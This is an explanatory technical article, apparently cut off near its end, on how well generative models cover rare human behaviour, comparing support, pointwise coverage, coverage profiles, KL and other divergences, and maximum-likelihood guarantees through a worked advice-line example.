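# Distributional coverage guarantees for generative models of human behaviour and preferences

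## What it means for a model to cover human behaviour

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples and produces new ones. Language models, which produce text, are the most familiar kind. A generative model of human behaviour produces examples of what people would do, such as the answers they would give in a survey, the choices they would make in an experiment, or the messages they would send to an office. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) present Chiron, a language model that they trained further on records of what people did, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Their training and test data contain about 1.4 million decisions from 78 social science experiments.

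A generative model of human behaviour has good coverage to the extent that it gives everything people do, including rare things, a fair share of its output. A model can sound entirely human and still have poor coverage. Common behaviour makes up most of the data, so a model that gets only that right will do well on most tests.

### The population, the dataset and the model

Suppose an organisation that runs an advice line by text message wants simulated callers to test new message-sorting software before real people depend on it. Of the messages people send, 90% are routine questions (A), 9% are complaints (B), 0.9% are requests to speak to a person (C) and 0.1% are reports that someone is in danger (D). These figures are invented, but the last is realistic in size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives early estimates of 0.05% for the share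 of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.15% for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The true frequencies of the four kinds of message form the target distribution, P. P(D) is the probability that the next message is a report of danger, here one in a thousand. The organisation does not know P. It has only a dataset of perhaps 1,000 stored messages, which the theory treats as independent random draws from P. A thousand draws contain one D on average, but more than a third of such datasets would contain none. The trained model has its own frequencies, called the model distribution, or Q. Q(D) is the probability that a message the model generates is a report of danger.

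Training uses the dataset to adjust Q. The most common method is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Suppose the dataset is ten messages, nine A's and then a B. A model with Q(A) = 90% and Q(B) = 10% produces that sequence with a probability of about 3.9% (0.9⁹ × 0.1). The probability falls to 0.9% if Q(B) is 1%, and to 0.1% if Q(B) is 50%, so maximum likelihood picks 10%. A model with Q(B) = 0 gives the whole dataset a probability of zero, however well it handles A. The other main method is adversarial training, which trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell generated messages from real ones, and trains the first model to produce messages that the discriminator classifies as real.

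Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the adversarial method with scoring by log probability, as in maximum likelihood, and finds a weakness in each. An imitator trained against a discriminator may differ from people in important ways that the discriminator cannot detect. With log-probability scoring, it is hard to tell when a model is doing badly in absolute terms.

### Three strengths of coverage

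Two hypothetical models of the advice line help distinguish the definitions. The first produces every unusual kind of message half as often as it really occurs. The second is almost perfect, except that it produces a report of danger once in a billion messages.

| Message | P | Halving model | One-in-a-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine question | 90% | 95% | 90.0999999% |
| B, complaint | 9% | 4.5% | 9% |
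| C, request for a person | 0.9% | 0.45% | 0.9% |
| D, report of danger | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.0000001% |

The weakest demand is that nothing people do is impossible under Q. This means that the support of Q must contain the support of P, where *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) defines the support of a distribution as the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Both models meet this demand, but that is of little use to the organisation. It would expect a thousand reports of danger among a million real messages, but would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding any among a million messages from the one-in-a-billion model.

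Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, ask for more. Their condition, pointwise coverage, is that

Q(x) ≥ ψP(x) for every outcome x,

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The halving model satisfies it with ψ = ½, since no kind of message falls below half its true frequency. For the one-in-a-billion model, Q(D) is a millionth of P(D), so the condition holds only if ψ is a millionth or less. Strictly speaking, then, that model does have pointwise coverage for *some* ψ, and so does any model with full support when the list of outcomes is finite. All the force of the definition lies in the size of ψ. Zhong and colleagues require it to be "reasonably large" and fix no threshold, though in a worked case for their own training algorithm they guarantee 1/30. At 1/30, Q(D) could not fall below one in 30,000, and the one-in-a-billion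 model fails by a wide margin.

A single worst outcome settles whether a model has pointwise coverage, no matter how rare the outcome is. The coverage profile, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define in *The Coverage Principle*, records how much behaviour a model neglects and how badly. For each number N from 1 upwards it is the share of P's probability that lies on outcomes the model makes at least N times too rare:

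Cov_N = the probability, when x is a draw from P, that P(x)/Q(x) ≥ N.

The number N comes from a common way of using language models, in which a developer draws N answers and keeps the best. If a good answer is N times too rare, the developer needs roughly N times as many draws to find it.

The halving model's profile is 10% at N = 2, because the model produces B, C and D exactly half as often as it should, and zero at every larger N. The one-in-a-billion model's profile is 0.1% at every N from 2 to a million. Someone who compared the models only at N = 2 would prefer the one-in-a-billion model, which hardly ever produces a report of danger.

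Pointwise coverage with a constant ψ is equivalent to a profile of zero at every N above 1/ψ. So the one-in-a-billion model fails if the organisation requires that no outcome be more than 100 times too rare. It passes if the organisation requires only that no more than 1% of behaviour be that rare, since D makes up 0.1% of behaviour. The profile weights each outcome by how often it happens, not by the harm of missing it. Whoever sets the tolerance therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a model that almost never produces reports of danger can pass.

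Chen and colleagues point out that modellers generally cannot measure the profile directly, because it depends on P, which they do not know. The same is true of ψ. In the advice-line example the true frequencies are assumed, but in practice a claim about coverage needs either a proof or an indirect measurement.

### Averages, human-like output and confidence intervals

A correct average is much easier to achieve than coverage. Suppose the four kinds of message take staff 2, 10, 20 and 60 minutes to handle. The average real message takes 2.94 minutes, and the average message from the one-in-a-billion model takes 2.88. The difference is about three and a half seconds, too small for anyone planning staff hours to notice that the emergencies are missing.

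Real models show a milder form of the same gap. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human answers to 133 questions. The model's average prediction for each question followed the human average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect fit), but its predictions for a typical question spread only 63% as widely as the human answers. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also warn that models close to the human mean can be far from the human distribution.

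Producing only human-like output is different from covering everything people do. A model that sends only routine questions never writes a message that a person would not write, but it omits a tenth of what people send. Sajjadi and colleagues call the human-likeness of a model's output *precision* and how much of the target it reproduces *recall*. They show two image generators, trained on handwritten digits, that score almost the same on a standard one-number measure of quality. One drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew poor digits but appeared to cover them all.

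Their formal definition splits each distribution into a shared part and a remainder. Q has precision α at recall β if some distribution μ makes up a share β of P and a share α of Q. When β = 1, μ is P itself, so Q is a mixture of P with weight α and some other distribution with weight 1 − α. Q(x) is then at least αP(x) everywhere, which is pointwise coverage with ψ = α. Pointwise coverage therefore allows a model to produce unrealistic output as well. A model that writes a realistic message half the time and gibberish the other half has ψ = ½, the same as the halving model.

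Statisticians also use "coverage" in an unrelated sense. They mean the proportion of confidence intervals, over many repetitions of the same method, that contain the true value. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses simulated survey answers to construct confidence sets with guaranteed coverage in this sense. The guarantee applies to the estimate, and the model behind it may still omit people. For example, if the organisation concludes that between 0% and 1% of messages report danger, its interval contains the true 0.1%, even if the simulator it used has never written such a message.

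### Single answers, whole people and people in situations

So far an outcome has been a single message. In one hypothetical population, half the people always turn left at a fork and half always turn right, while in another everyone tosses a coin each time. If we observe one choice per person, both populations give 50% left and 50% right, so a model that tosses a coin matches either one exactly, with ψ = 1.

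The match disappears when we observe ten choices per person. In the population of fixed habits, half the people go left all ten times. The coin-tossing model produces ten lefts only once in 1,024 attempts, which is 512 times too rare, and nearly all of its simulated people mix left and right, which nobody in that population does. With thirty choices, the factor is over 500 million. The opposite mistake is worse by the standard of support. A model of fixed habits, applied to a population of coin-tossers, gives zero probability to every mixed sequence, and over ten choices mixed sequences are 99.8% of what those people do.

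More data of the same kind does not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this for anonymous choices between two options in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. If left scores +1 and right scores −1, each person has a long-run average score. The data reveal the mean of these averages, which is 0 in both populations, but not their variance across people, which is 0 for the coin-tossers and 1 for the people of fixed habits. An even split between left and right is consistent with any variance from 0 to 1. It is also consistent with a third population, in which nobody has a preference and the form forces everyone to tick a box.

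Asking the same person twice does distinguish the two populations. Saravanan and colleagues show that answers from two different people disagree more often than two answers from the same person, and that the gap between these rates is exactly half the variance. In both populations, two different people disagree half the time. A person with fixed habits gives the same answer both times, so the gap is ½, while a coin-tosser's two answers differ half the time, so the gap is 0. The proof assumes that a person's second answer depends on the first only through their settled views, which may not hold for respondents who remember their first answer.

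Simulated respondents compare poorly with real people who are surveyed twice. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave language models the profiles of actual respondents and found that the models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of humans. The usual remedy, making the model answer more randomly, weakened these correlations, but it put variation that should exist between people into each simulated person's own answers. With one of the models, Qwen, the simulated people's consistency over a ten-day interval fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

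A model can cover whole people and still fail to match particular ones. Ahn and colleagues note that shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the respondents keeps the average and spread the same but gives every prediction to the wrong person. Something close to this happened in their data when they trained GPT-4.1 further on human answers. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less of what was distinctive in each person's answers to particular questions. That may not matter for the advice line, which needs a realistic crowd. A firm that wants to fill in a named customer's missing answers also needs the predictions to match that customer.

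The same difficulty arises when behaviour varies by situation. Suppose that 1% of messages arrive after midnight and that 5% of those report danger, which accounts for half of all such reports. A model that produces reports of danger at the same rate at every hour has the correct overall rate, Q(D) = 0.1%, but makes them 50 times too rare after midnight. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, which draws a prompt and then an answer to it, this error is visible only if the hour is part of the prompt. The night-time reports then appear in the profile as 0.05% of behaviour at N = 50.

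### Who wants the guarantee

Designers of systems that imitate people want coverage because the behaviour that makes a person safe to imitate may be rare. A careful person might answer a thousand questions and decline one because answering would hurt somebody. An imitator that fails to reproduce that refusal is not careful, even though it agrees with her 99.9% of the time.

Survey researchers want to know whether simulated respondents can stand in for real ones. In the method that Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes, every member of a human panel has a "digital twin", a simulated respondent with that person's characteristics and a complete set of answers, so the model has to cover a population of whole people. Coverage can fail even for answers to a single question. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that 69%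 of American adults were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 100% of the respondents simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 70% of those simulated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Allowing for rounding, the remaining three in ten Americans were at least sixty times too rare in the GPT-5.1 simulation.

Developers who train models on preferences face the left/right problem in its simplest form. Their data typically record which of two answers someone preferred, but often not who that person was. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no method in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can reliably estimate how much people's preferences differ, however much data the developer collects. A 50/50 split might call for two versions of the product or for no change at all, and Saravanan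 and colleagues prove that no test on anonymous choices can determine which.

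## What a small divergence does and does not guarantee

Training a generative model usually means reducing a divergence, a number that is zero when the model distribution Q equals the target distribution P and positive when they differ. How much a small divergence implies about coverage depends on which divergence it is and on how rare the behaviour is. A small divergence often implies almost nothing about coverage of behaviour as rare as a report of danger (D, 0.1% of messages to the advice line).

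### Five measures of difference

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event, including events that combine several outcomes. The halving model produces B, C or D 5% of the time instead of 10%, so its total variation from P is 0.05.

The two KL divergences, which take their name from Kullback and Leibler, average the logarithm of a ratio:

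forward KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

Here Σ means a sum over all outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. Forward KL weights each outcome by how often people produce it, and reverse KL weights it by how often the model does. If a model never produces D, D adds nothing to reverse KL but makes forward KL infinite, because its term there is 0.001 × ln(0.001/0).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q). In *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019), it is half the average of ln(P/M) under P plus half the average of ln(Q/M) under Q. Since M assigns every outcome at least half the probability that P or Q does, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

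Wasserstein distance, which also requires a distance between outcomes, is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn Q into P. For the advice line, the distance between two messages could be the difference in the staff time they take (2, 10, 20 and 60 minutes for A to D).

The table shows all five measures for the halving model, the one-in-a-billion model and two new models. One new model sets Q(D) to zero and the other sets it to one in a million. Both scale up A, B and C in proportion.

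| Model | Total variation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.0046 | 0.47 |
| One in a million | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 | 0.00034 | 0.057 |
| One in a billion | 0.0010 | 0.013 | 0.0010 | 0.00035 | 0.058 |
| D dropped | 0.0010 | infinite | 0.0010 | 0.00035 | 0.057 |

Of the four models, only the halving model would give the organisation a usable number of danger reports, yet four of the five measures rank it last. Forward KL rules out the model that drops D, but it still gives a better score to the one-in-a-billion model than to the halving model.

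All five measures are zero only when Q equals P (for Wasserstein distance, as long as no two different outcomes are at distance zero), so a model that reached zero on any of them would have perfect coverage. But training stops short of zero, and Zhong and colleagues call reaching it "virtually a mission impossible". In practice, then, it matters which failures a small positive value rules out.

Total variation gives the simplest guarantee. If it is at most ε, every event with probability p under P has probability at least p − ε under Q. With ε = 0.001, complaints (B) must make up at least 8.9% of the output and requests for a person (C) at least 0.8%, but the minimum for D is zero. Total variation also limits the coverage profile. If a share s of behaviour is at least N times too rare under Q, then Q gives that behaviour probability at most s/N, so total variation is at least s(1 − 1/N).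 With a total variation of 0.001, no more than 0.2% of behaviour can be two or more times too rare. The bound does not identify which behaviour that is, so it is a weaker guarantee when particular rare behaviours matter.

Good pointwise coverage limits divergence, but a small divergence need not bring good coverage. Zhong and colleagues prove that pointwise coverage with constant ψ limits total variation to at most 1 − ψ. It also limits forward KL to at most ln(1/ψ), because no ratio P(x)/Q(x) can exceed 1/ψ.

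### The price of leaving something out

All of these measures except Wasserstein distance belong to one family, the f-divergences. Each member starts from a convex function f (one whose slope never decreases) with f(1) = 0, and averages it over the model's output:

D_f(P, Q) = Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)).

The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is undefined when Q(x) is zero, so the contribution of an outcome that Q omits is found by letting Q(x) shrink towards zero. If t is the ratio, the contribution of x is P(x) × f(t)/t, and t grows without limit. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) calls the limit of f(t)/t the maximal slope of f. Together, the outcomes Q omits add their total probability under P, multiplied by this slope, to the divergence. The slope is finite if f eventually grows no faster than a straight line, and infinite if it grows faster.

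| Divergence | f(t) | Price per unit omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | the larger of t − 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − ln t | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[t ln t − (t + 1) ln((t + 1)/2)] | ½ ln 2, about 0.35 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | infinite |
| Forward KL | t ln t − t + 1 | infinite |

Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, so each function here is written with its minimum at t = 1. Then scaling A, B and C up slightly adds almost nothing to the divergence, and nearly all of it comes from the omitted outcome. For the model that drops D, that contribution is 0.001 × f(0), which is 0.001 for total variation and reverse KL and 0.00035 for Jensen–Shannon, as in the first table.

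A second penalty applies to outcomes that the model produces and people never do. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) splits an f-divergence into one term for outcomes that P and Q share, one for outcomes that P lacks and one for outcomes that Q lacks. The penalty per unit of probability that the model gives to outcomes people never produce is f(0), which is infinite for reverse KL and 1 for forward KL in the version above. When both penalties are finite, a bound in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) implies that the divergence is at most their sum times the total variation. Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, never exceeds 0.69 times total variation. A developer who worries that total variation is insensitive to rare behaviour therefore gains nothing by switching to Jensen–Shannon or squared Hellinger, because both are small whenever total variation is small.

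Wasserstein distance works differently, because the developer chooses the distances between messages. If D were 1,000 units away from every other message, dropping it would add a full unit to the Wasserstein distance. But this protects only the rare messages that the developer knows beforehand are important.

The infinite penalty in forward KL is a limited deterrent because it applies only when the model gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. Language models compute their probabilities with a function called softmax, which exponentiates a score for each option and divides by the total, so the result is always above zero. They can still make an outcome extremely rare, and forward KL rises only logarithmically as the outcome's probability falls. Each further thousandfold cut in Q(D) adds about 0.007, because D has a weight of 0.001 in the average and ln 1,000 is about 6.9.

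### How low a rare outcome can go

Suppose a developer knows that forward KL is at most κ and wants to know how small Q(D) could be. Let α = P(D) and q = Q(D). Both steps of the derivation appear in the proofs of Gerchinovitz and colleagues.

The first is to merge A, B and C into a single outcome, "not D". Merging outcomes can never increase an f-divergence, since it only removes detail that might tell the two distributions apart. The forward KL of the simplified pair is therefore at most κ as well:

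α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)) ≤ κ.

The second step is to collect the terms that contain only α. They add up to −h(α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no event is. Two terms remain on the left, α ln(1/q) and (1 − α) ln(1/(1 − q)). The second is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it:

α ln(1/q) ≤ κ + h(α), and therefore Q(D) ≥ exp(−(κ + h(α))/α).

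For α = 0.001, the binary entropy is about 0.0079. A forward KL of 0.01 then guarantees only that Q(D) is at least 1.7 in 100 million, which would make D about 60,000 times too rare. This bound can't be improved much, because a model with Q(D) at that level and the other messages scaled up in proportion has a forward KL of 0.01.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues replace h(α) with its maximum, ln 2, which simplifies the formula and suits their purposes. For a rare event, however, this substitution lowers the guaranteed minimum for Q(D) to about one in 10³⁰⁵, which is too small to be useful.

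For rare outcomes, h(α)/α is just under ln(1/α) + 1, so an outcome of frequency α can be at most about e^(1 + κ/α) times too rare. This limit depends on the size of the divergence relative to the frequency of the outcome. At κ = 0.01, requests for a person (0.9% of messages) can be at most about eight times too rare, but for reports of danger the exponent is 11 and the limit is about 60,000 times. To be sure that reports of danger occur at least half as often as they should, the organisation would need a forward KL below about 0.0002.

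Some papers state the guarantee in a way that hides this. *TMPO* (2026), a training method for diffusion models (generators that turn random noise into data step by step), claims a "mode-covering guarantee" for forward KL. A mode is a region where the target's probability is concentrated. The claim rests on Pinsker's inequality, which states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so no mode can lose more than that amount of probability. This is correct, but a forward KL of 0.01 permits a loss of 7 percentage points, and three of the four kinds of message at the advice line could lose at least three quarters of their frequency within that limit. The inequality guarantees that D keeps any of its frequency only when forward KL is below two in a million.

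### Models that cannot match their target

So far we have considered models that could have matched P exactly but did not. When a model cannot match P exactly, the choice of divergence determines which error it makes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) uses the standard illustration, in which a single bell curve is fitted to two separate groups.

Suppose people place themselves on a political scale and form two equal camps, centred on −5 and +5, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model can fit only one bell curve. Minimising forward KL gives that curve the same mean and variance as the population, which is why *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this kind of fit as moment-matching. The curve has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so it covers both camps, but it peaks at 0, where there are almost no real people. About 30% of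 simulated people fall between −2 and +2, compared with about 0.1% of real people.

Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on top of one camp. The simulated people are realistic, but the other half of the population is missing, even though the reverse KL is only ln 2, or 0.69. This model's forward KL is about 24, compared with 0.94 for the wide curve. It is finite because a bell curve never reaches zero.

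If the camps had unequal sizes, say 90% and 10%, the best reverse-KL curve would sit on the larger one, but training might not find it. According to *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, gradient descent, which improves a model by small steps, can leave the curve stuck on a worse mode. A curve that began near the small camp could stay there and omit 90% of the population.

Zhong and colleagues use a target with three groups, each a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The central group has 90% of the probability, and the two side groups, at −10 and +10, have 5% each. A single bell curve on the central group has a total variation distance from the target of at most 0.1 and, by their figure, a reverse KL of at most 0.16. Yet it generates samples from the regions of the side groups with a probability of about 10⁻⁹, which is a hundred million times lower than the correct value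 of about 0.1.

For the same target, the curve with the lowest forward KL has a standard deviation of about 3.3. It puts about 7% of its output in the side regions, but about 30% in the gaps between 3 and 6 on either side, where the target has 0.2%. Its total variation distance from the target is therefore at least 0.29, so a developer who chose between the two models by total variation would pick the one that drops the side groups.

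Lucas and colleagues explain this weakness of forward KL, the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises. Forward KL measures how much of the model's probability falls away from the data, but not where. If 5% of a model's output is something no caller would write and the rest matches the data's proportions, forward KL is about 0.05, whether that 5% is harmless gibberish or a convincing threat. With unlimited capacity and data the problem would disappear, because any probability placed on invented behaviour lowers the likelihood of the real data.

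### Does forward KL cover and reverse KL seek?

Examples like these gave rise to a common rule of thumb that forward KL is "mode-covering" and reverse KL is "mode-seeking". The rule holds when a single bell curve is fitted to two distant groups, but it is wrong as a general claim about the two divergences, because the result depends as much on the model as on the formula.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) restrict the rule to models too inflexible to bring the divergence to zero. They fitted a two-humped target twice, first with a single bell curve and then with a model that could give each outcome its own probability. The bell curve behaved as the rule predicts, but the flexible model approximated both humps under either divergence. They mainly study a different use of KL, as a penalty in preference training,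 where the target itself may lack diversity.

Even a single bell curve fitted by reverse KL does not always concentrate on one group. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a fit that covered both groups and the valley between them. Reverse KL equals the average of −ln P under Q minus the entropy of Q, where P is the real distribution and Q is the fitted one. Entropy is the average of −ln Q under Q and measures how spread out Q is, so spreading out helps to lower reverse KL. If the valley is not too deep, the gain in entropy can outweigh the penalty for generating people who are rare in reality.

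When the model can represent P, forward and reverse KL have the same minimum, and *SelecTKD* (2025) argues that training with either one converges to it. The two are also nearly equal close to the minimum. If Q(D) is 0.09% instead of 0.1%, and the other probabilities keep their proportions, forward KL is 5.4 millionths and reverse KL is 5.2 millionths. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that, near the minimum, both divergences push the model in the same direction to first order. A model that starts close to a target it can match will therefore follow practically the same path under either one.

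A model that starts far from the correct distribution may not reach it. Suppose the one-in-a-billion model has a separate softmax score for D. The slope of forward KL with respect to that score is Q(D) − P(D), or about −0.001. For reverse KL, the slope is Q(D) times the difference between ln(Q(D)/P(D)) and the reverse KL itself, or about −0.000000014. Both slopes are negative, so gradient descent raises the score, but the slope under forward KL is some 70,000 times larger. Plain gradient descent on reverse KL would barely move D in any realistic amount of time, although the correct distribution is the only one giving every outcome a positive probability at which it would stop. An optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the slope, such as the widely used Adam, removes most of that handicap in this simple case.

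The training method can also cancel the difference between divergences. Shen, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Bidirectional Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Gradient Estimation*, show that the training signals from different f-divergences differ only by a scaling factor that depends on the ratio of P to Q. Very large or very small factors make training unstable, so they limit the range, and in one variant they set every factor to 1, which means the choice of divergence has no effect on the algorithm. They also note that earlier experiments had not properly confirmed forward KL's supposed advantage against mode collapse, partly because they lacked effective optimisation, and offer their own results as better evidence for it.

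Whether language models are rich enough for the difference to vanish is an empirical question. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that they usually are not rich enough in distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output. Students are often much smaller than their teachers, and training does not reach the exact optimum.

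Zucchet and Linderman first tested this on a one-layer model that had to learn a separate distribution over 64 possible next words for each of many contexts. With few contexts, the model could match nearly all the distributions, and the choice of divergence made almost no difference to its entropy. With more contexts, the model's distributions were more spread out than their targets under forward KL and less spread out under reverse KL. When the task became harder still, they were too spread out under reverse KL as well, the opposite of what the term "mode-seeking" would suggest.

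Zucchet and Linderman show that once training with forward KL has settled, a softmax model's average entropy exactly equals the target's average entropy plus the remaining forward KL. Measurements on OLMo 2, a family of openly available language models, agreed closely with this on the data each model had last trained on. They conclude that pretrained models tend to put probability outside the range of their data more than they overstate the most likely words. In a separate experiment, they distilled larger Qwen3 models into a small one. With every teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, so the rule of thumb did describe the overall spread for a student of that size.

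A simulator can match or exceed the entropy of real behaviour and still omit some of it. A simulator of the advice line that sends 88% A, 11% B, 1% C and no D has an entropy of 0.40, compared with 0.36 for the real callers. A small forward KL would rule out a zero probability for D, but by the bound above, D could still be tens of thousands of times too rare.

The starting point also matters for an existing language model, because it already has many modes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that the usual intuition then reverses. As the model learns a new target, forward KL can draw probability away from old behaviour that the target does not contain, while reverse KL can move one mode towards the target and leave the old one in place. The breadth the model keeps in that case comes from its earlier training and may not match the breadth of the people it is supposed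 to represent.

An organisation that imitates people often cannot choose freely between forward and reverse KL. Reverse KL requires the target's probability for whatever the model generates, and Zucchet and Linderman point out that it cannot be computed from samples of the target alone. A teacher model can supply those probabilities, but the organisation may have only samples, such as a thousand stored messages. It can then use maximum likelihood, which needs only samples, or train a discriminator to estimate the ratio between the target's probabilities and the model's.

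## What maximum likelihood guarantees from a finite sample

An organisation with a thousand stored messages can measure how well a model Q predicts them by computing its log loss, the average of −ln Q(x) over the messages. It can't measure how far the model's distribution is from that of the people who sent them. The model with the lowest log loss has the highest likelihood on those messages.

If the messages are independent draws from P, the expected log loss is

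Σ P(x) ln(1/Q(x)) = forward KL + entropy of P.

The entropy of P doesn't depend on the model, so the difference between two models' log losses estimates the difference between their forward KLs. For the advice line the entropy is 0.361, which is also the log loss the perfect model would have on a very large sample. The one-in-a-million model would have a log loss of 0.367 and the halving model 0.381.

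The level of the log loss is harder to interpret. An organisation that observes a log loss of 0.367 cannot tell whether its model has a forward KL of 0.006 or the model is perfect and callers are slightly less predictable than the organisation thought. Chen and colleagues note that, for this reason, one generally cannot estimate forward KL from samples. Distillation from a teacher model is an exception. The log loss gives only an upper limit on forward KL, and a limit of 0.367 is not much use when the divergence is 0.006.

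A small sample can also reverse the ranking. The one-in-a-million model gives every message except a report of danger (D) about 0.1% more probability than the perfect model does, so a dataset of 1,000 messages with no D is about 2.7 times as likely under it. A single D in the data would put the perfect model ahead again, because the one-in-a-million model gives D only a thousandth of the probability that the perfect model does.

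### From a small divergence to good coverage

Suppose that a developer does know the forward KL. Chen and colleagues turn it into a limit on the coverage profile, for any N above e (about 2.72):

Cov_N ≤ forward KL / ln(N/e).

The proof uses the version of forward KL from the table of f-divergences, in which an outcome with ratio t = P(x)/Q(x) contributes P(x) × (ln t − 1 + 1/t). The factor in parentheses is never negative, and it grows with t above t = 1. Outcomes that are at least N times too rare therefore contribute at least ln N − 1 = ln(N/e) per unit of their probability under P. Since no contribution is negative, their total cannexceed the whole divergence.

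For the one-in-a-million model and N = 1,000, the bound is 0.0059/5.91, or 0.0010. The true value is 0.001, because D is exactly 1,000 times too rare. The bound is much looser for the halving model, where it allows up to 0.35% of behaviour to be 1,000 times too rare, although the true share is zero.

The limit on Cov_N becomes looser still when an outcome is a whole message rather than one of four labels. A language model writes a message as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the forward KL of the message is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If each of 200 tokens adds 0.05, the total is 10, and the limit stays above 100% until N passes about 60,000. More careful training cannot always avoid this growth. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method that returns a model from this class, there is some target for which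 the forward KL is at least H/4n with a probability of at least a quarter, where H is the length of the sequence and n is the number of examples.

Coverage need not deteriorate in the same way. In one of their experiments, small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) learned to find paths through artificial graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final forward KL grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile did not depend on it. The task included 5% of problems whose rule was too hard to learn from the data. The model's errors on these problems raised forward KL by more on longer paths, but could never add more than 5 percentage points to the profile.

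### Good coverage with an infinite divergence

The two measures give completely different results in the simplest case that Chen and colleagues analyse, which has only two outcomes. For the advice line, these could be "D" and "not D", with P(D) = p. Maximum likelihood sets Q(D) to the frequency of D in the data. A dataset of any size has some chance of containing no D, in which case Q(D) is zero and the forward KL is infinite. The *expected* forward KL is therefore infinite for every n.

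If n is large compared with 1/p, the observed frequency of D is very likely to be at least half of p, so the model underestimates the probability of D by at most a factor of two. With 10,000 messages and p = 0.001, the chance that the observed frequency is this high is about 97%. If n is not large compared with 1/p, the data may contain no D, but the model can then lose at most a fraction p of behaviour, and p is no more than a modest multiple of 1/n. In both cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most a constant times ln(1/δ)/n for every N above 2.

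This guarantee holds, but half of it relies on disregarding whatever is too rare to appear in the data. That half applies to an organisation with 1,000 messages, so its coverage error stays within the guaranteed limit even if its simulator never produces a report of danger.

### The theorem for general models

Chen and colleagues extend this result to almost any class of models, using a measure of how rich the class is. Let M(α) be the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class has a representative whose log probability for every outcome is within α of the model's. Statisticians call this a covering number, which is unrelated to coverage of behaviour. At α = ln 2, a representative's probabilities are within a factor of two of the model's. A larger α requires fewer representatives.

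The theorem also assumes *realisability*, which means that the true distribution P is one of the models in the class. Let Q be the maximum likelihood model from n independent draws. For any N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Cov_N ≤ C × [ (1/ln N) × min over ε of (ln M(ε)/n + ε) + (ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ))/n ],

where C and c are constants that do not depend on the problem.

The first term inside the square brackets, the fine term, measures the class in detail because the best ε is usually small. It shrinks as 1/ln N, so it is three times smaller at N = 1,000 than at N = 10, which makes severe neglect rarer than mild neglect. The second term, the coarse term, comes from behaviour that the data happen to miss. It has no factor of 1/ln N, but it measures the class only roughly, because it counts two models as the same if their probabilities agree to within a factor of N^c.

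Neither term contains the sequence length explicitly, and neither contains the largest possible ratio of P to Q, which usually appears in bounds on forward KL. For a class with d adjustable parameters, the theorem bounds the coverage error at roughly d/n, apart from constants and logarithms. A model of the four kinds of message has three free parameters, so with 1,000 messages the bound is around 0.3%, three times the frequency of D.

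### Why it works, and why both terms are needed

The proof shows that a model with poor coverage cannot have the highest likelihood. Suppose that a share s of behaviour is at least N times too rare under some model. In a large sample, about a share s of the examples will be such behaviour, and the model's log likelihood on each will be at least ln N lower than P's. Chen and colleagues show that, for all models in the class at once, the share in the sample is at least about half of s, minus an allowance for sampling error. That allowance becomes the coarse term. It depends only on a rough description of the class, because the proof uses whether a ratio exceeds N, not its exact value.

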